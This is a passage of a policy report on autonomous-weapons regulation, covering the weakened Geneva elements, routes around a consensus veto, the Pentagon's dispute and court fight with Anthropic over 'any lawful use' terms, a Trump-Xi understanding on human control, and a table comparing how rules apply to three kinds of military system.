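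For the weapons that remain, the elements call for a responsible human chain of command. They also call for states to set suitable limits on the types of target and on the operation's duration and area, and to make it possible to stop the weapon where feasible. They include measures against biased data and automation bias, and the principle that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The measures are sensible, and several address failures that have already happened, such as a drone striking far from any target its planners chose.

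The text became weaker before it was adopted. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft's definition and prohibitions. According to 日本時事新聞, a ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was left out of the final version. The elements also lack the ban the ICRC wants on autonomous weapons that target people. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, recorded Belgium warning during the talks against a "consensus spree" in which states reach agreement by deleting paragraphs.

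### Ways around a veto

Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to another route for the majority, Article 8 of the convention, under which a state can propose a protocol in writing. If at least 65 of the 128 parties agree, the UN secretary-general must convene a conference that all states can attend. If most of the 98 supporters are parties, they can force a conference. It is less certain that they could outvote an objector there, because Article 8 requires protocols to be agreed by a conference with "the full participation of all States represented".

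States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. That treaty changed the behaviour even of some countries that stayed out of it, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European states near Russia left after the invasion of Ukraine. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that joined, and the states whose software and drones feature in most of the documented cases would probably not join. Supporters can fairly answer that a consensus text that demands nothing of those states would not restrain them either.

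### Anthropic's limits and "any lawful use"

In the United States, a dispute over autonomous weapons centered on a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The military had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

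Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute based on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order also applied to other contractors, but only in their work for the Pentagon.

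Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. The results so far conflict.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporary order in Anthropic's favour |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the exclusion |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Finds one designation unlawful |
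| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Federal appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the government's case after the April ruling, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with the president, Thayer (2026) adds that commanders cannot plan around essential software if its supplier keeps a say over lawful uses. This concern is serious because a company's managers, unlike officers, answer to owners rather than elected leaders, and a dispute over contract terms during a battle could get people killed.

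Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for defence. In court, the company has mostly argued about power and procedure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises the company's October petition. In it, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

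Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Anthropic does not claim that the Pentagon has to buy Claude. They disagree about whether the department could not only end the contract but also label Anthropic a security risk. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit stated that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses prompted the label. The appeals court majority later found "ample support" for it.

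The rehearing request still seems to be open. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split panel and a conflicting ruling in California make a rehearing more likely than usual.

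Neither court was asked to decide whether autonomous weapons are legal. The phrase "any lawful use" therefore limits the military only as far as existing law does, and existing law does not forbid such weapons. Anthropic's prohibition went further, but it applied only to Anthropic's model, and the Pentagon had contracts with three other suppliers. The most important use of Claude in Iran was suggesting targets for officers to approve. That is not autonomous warfare in the usual sense, so the contract would probably have allowed it.

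### The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

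In a firmer understanding from November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published summary. The 2026 version reportedly covers far more decisions but exists only in officials' remarks. Nobody can verify compliance with it, and "involved" is so broad that it could describe the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender.

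The shared phrase may still give diplomats something to build on, and China has now publicly accepted the principle in its own words. But the United States had voted against the UN resolution only weeks earlier, and China had abstained, so neither government seems ready to turn the principle into a rule.

### Three systems under the same rules

The table applies these rules to three kinds of system, as if an American force used each one and Claude were part of the software. In reality, the directive does not bind Russia or Ukraine, and Anthropic's limits applied only to its customers.

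| Rule | Drone that a pilot locks onto a target | Drone that seeks its own target | Platform that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war on attacks | Applies | Applies | Applies to the strikes |
| Weapons review | Applies | Applies | Disputed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Applies, without senior review | Applies, with senior review unless officials waive it | Does not apply, or applies without senior review |
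| Geneva elements | Do not apply | Apply in most cases | Do not apply |
| Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare | Probably allows it | Forbids it | Probably allows it |
| Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it | Allows it | Probably forbids it | Allows it |

The Geneva elements do not cover locked drones, because the pilot picks the vehicle and the moment. Their call for a way to stop the weapon therefore does not apply to these drones, although it would be useful for them. The duty to call off an attack depends on what is feasible, so it gives little protection once the link fails. A lawyer would instead ask whether it was reasonable to set the lock at all.

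The new rules are meant to cover target-seeking drones, but Russia could argue that they exclude the Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia because its planners decided the specific target and the timing when they chose the petrol station. That argument works only if a "specific target" can be a whole site. Negotiators could close this gap by stating how far and for how long a weapon may search before the software is considered to have chosen the target. A drone that patrols a road for half an hour and attacks the first lorry it recognises would be covered in any case, because nobody decided the timing.

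The Russian drones that reportedly struck at random over Kyiv may also fall outside the elements. The problem there is that existing law is not enforced, and a new definition would not change that.

None of the special rules in the table covers recommendation platforms. The law of war still covers the strikes, and the UN mission on Iran relied on that law when it found reasonable grounds to call the attack on the Minab school a war crime. That finding came almost seven months after the children died. A weapons review might have come earlier, but states disagree about whether planning software is a new "means or method of warfare", the treaty language for what a review covers. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems.

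The elements' measures against automation bias and biased data apply only to weapons that act without an operator, though they would suit Lavender and Maven better than almost any weapon. The broadest text that covers such platforms is a nonbinding political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It asks states to train the people who use or approve these systems to guard against automation bias.

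Some campaigners want the Geneva process to go further. Løvold quotes Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, whose criticism of the outcome included "AI in the targeting cycle". Governments have a fair reason to hesitate, because a rule for all software that helps to choose targets could also cover digital maps and databases. They could avoid that problem by regulating how targets are approved, without defining the software. For example, they could require a recent image and an independent second check for every fixed site. Such a rule would apply equally to targets from Maven and from paper files, and a state could adopt it without waiting for an agreement in Geneva.
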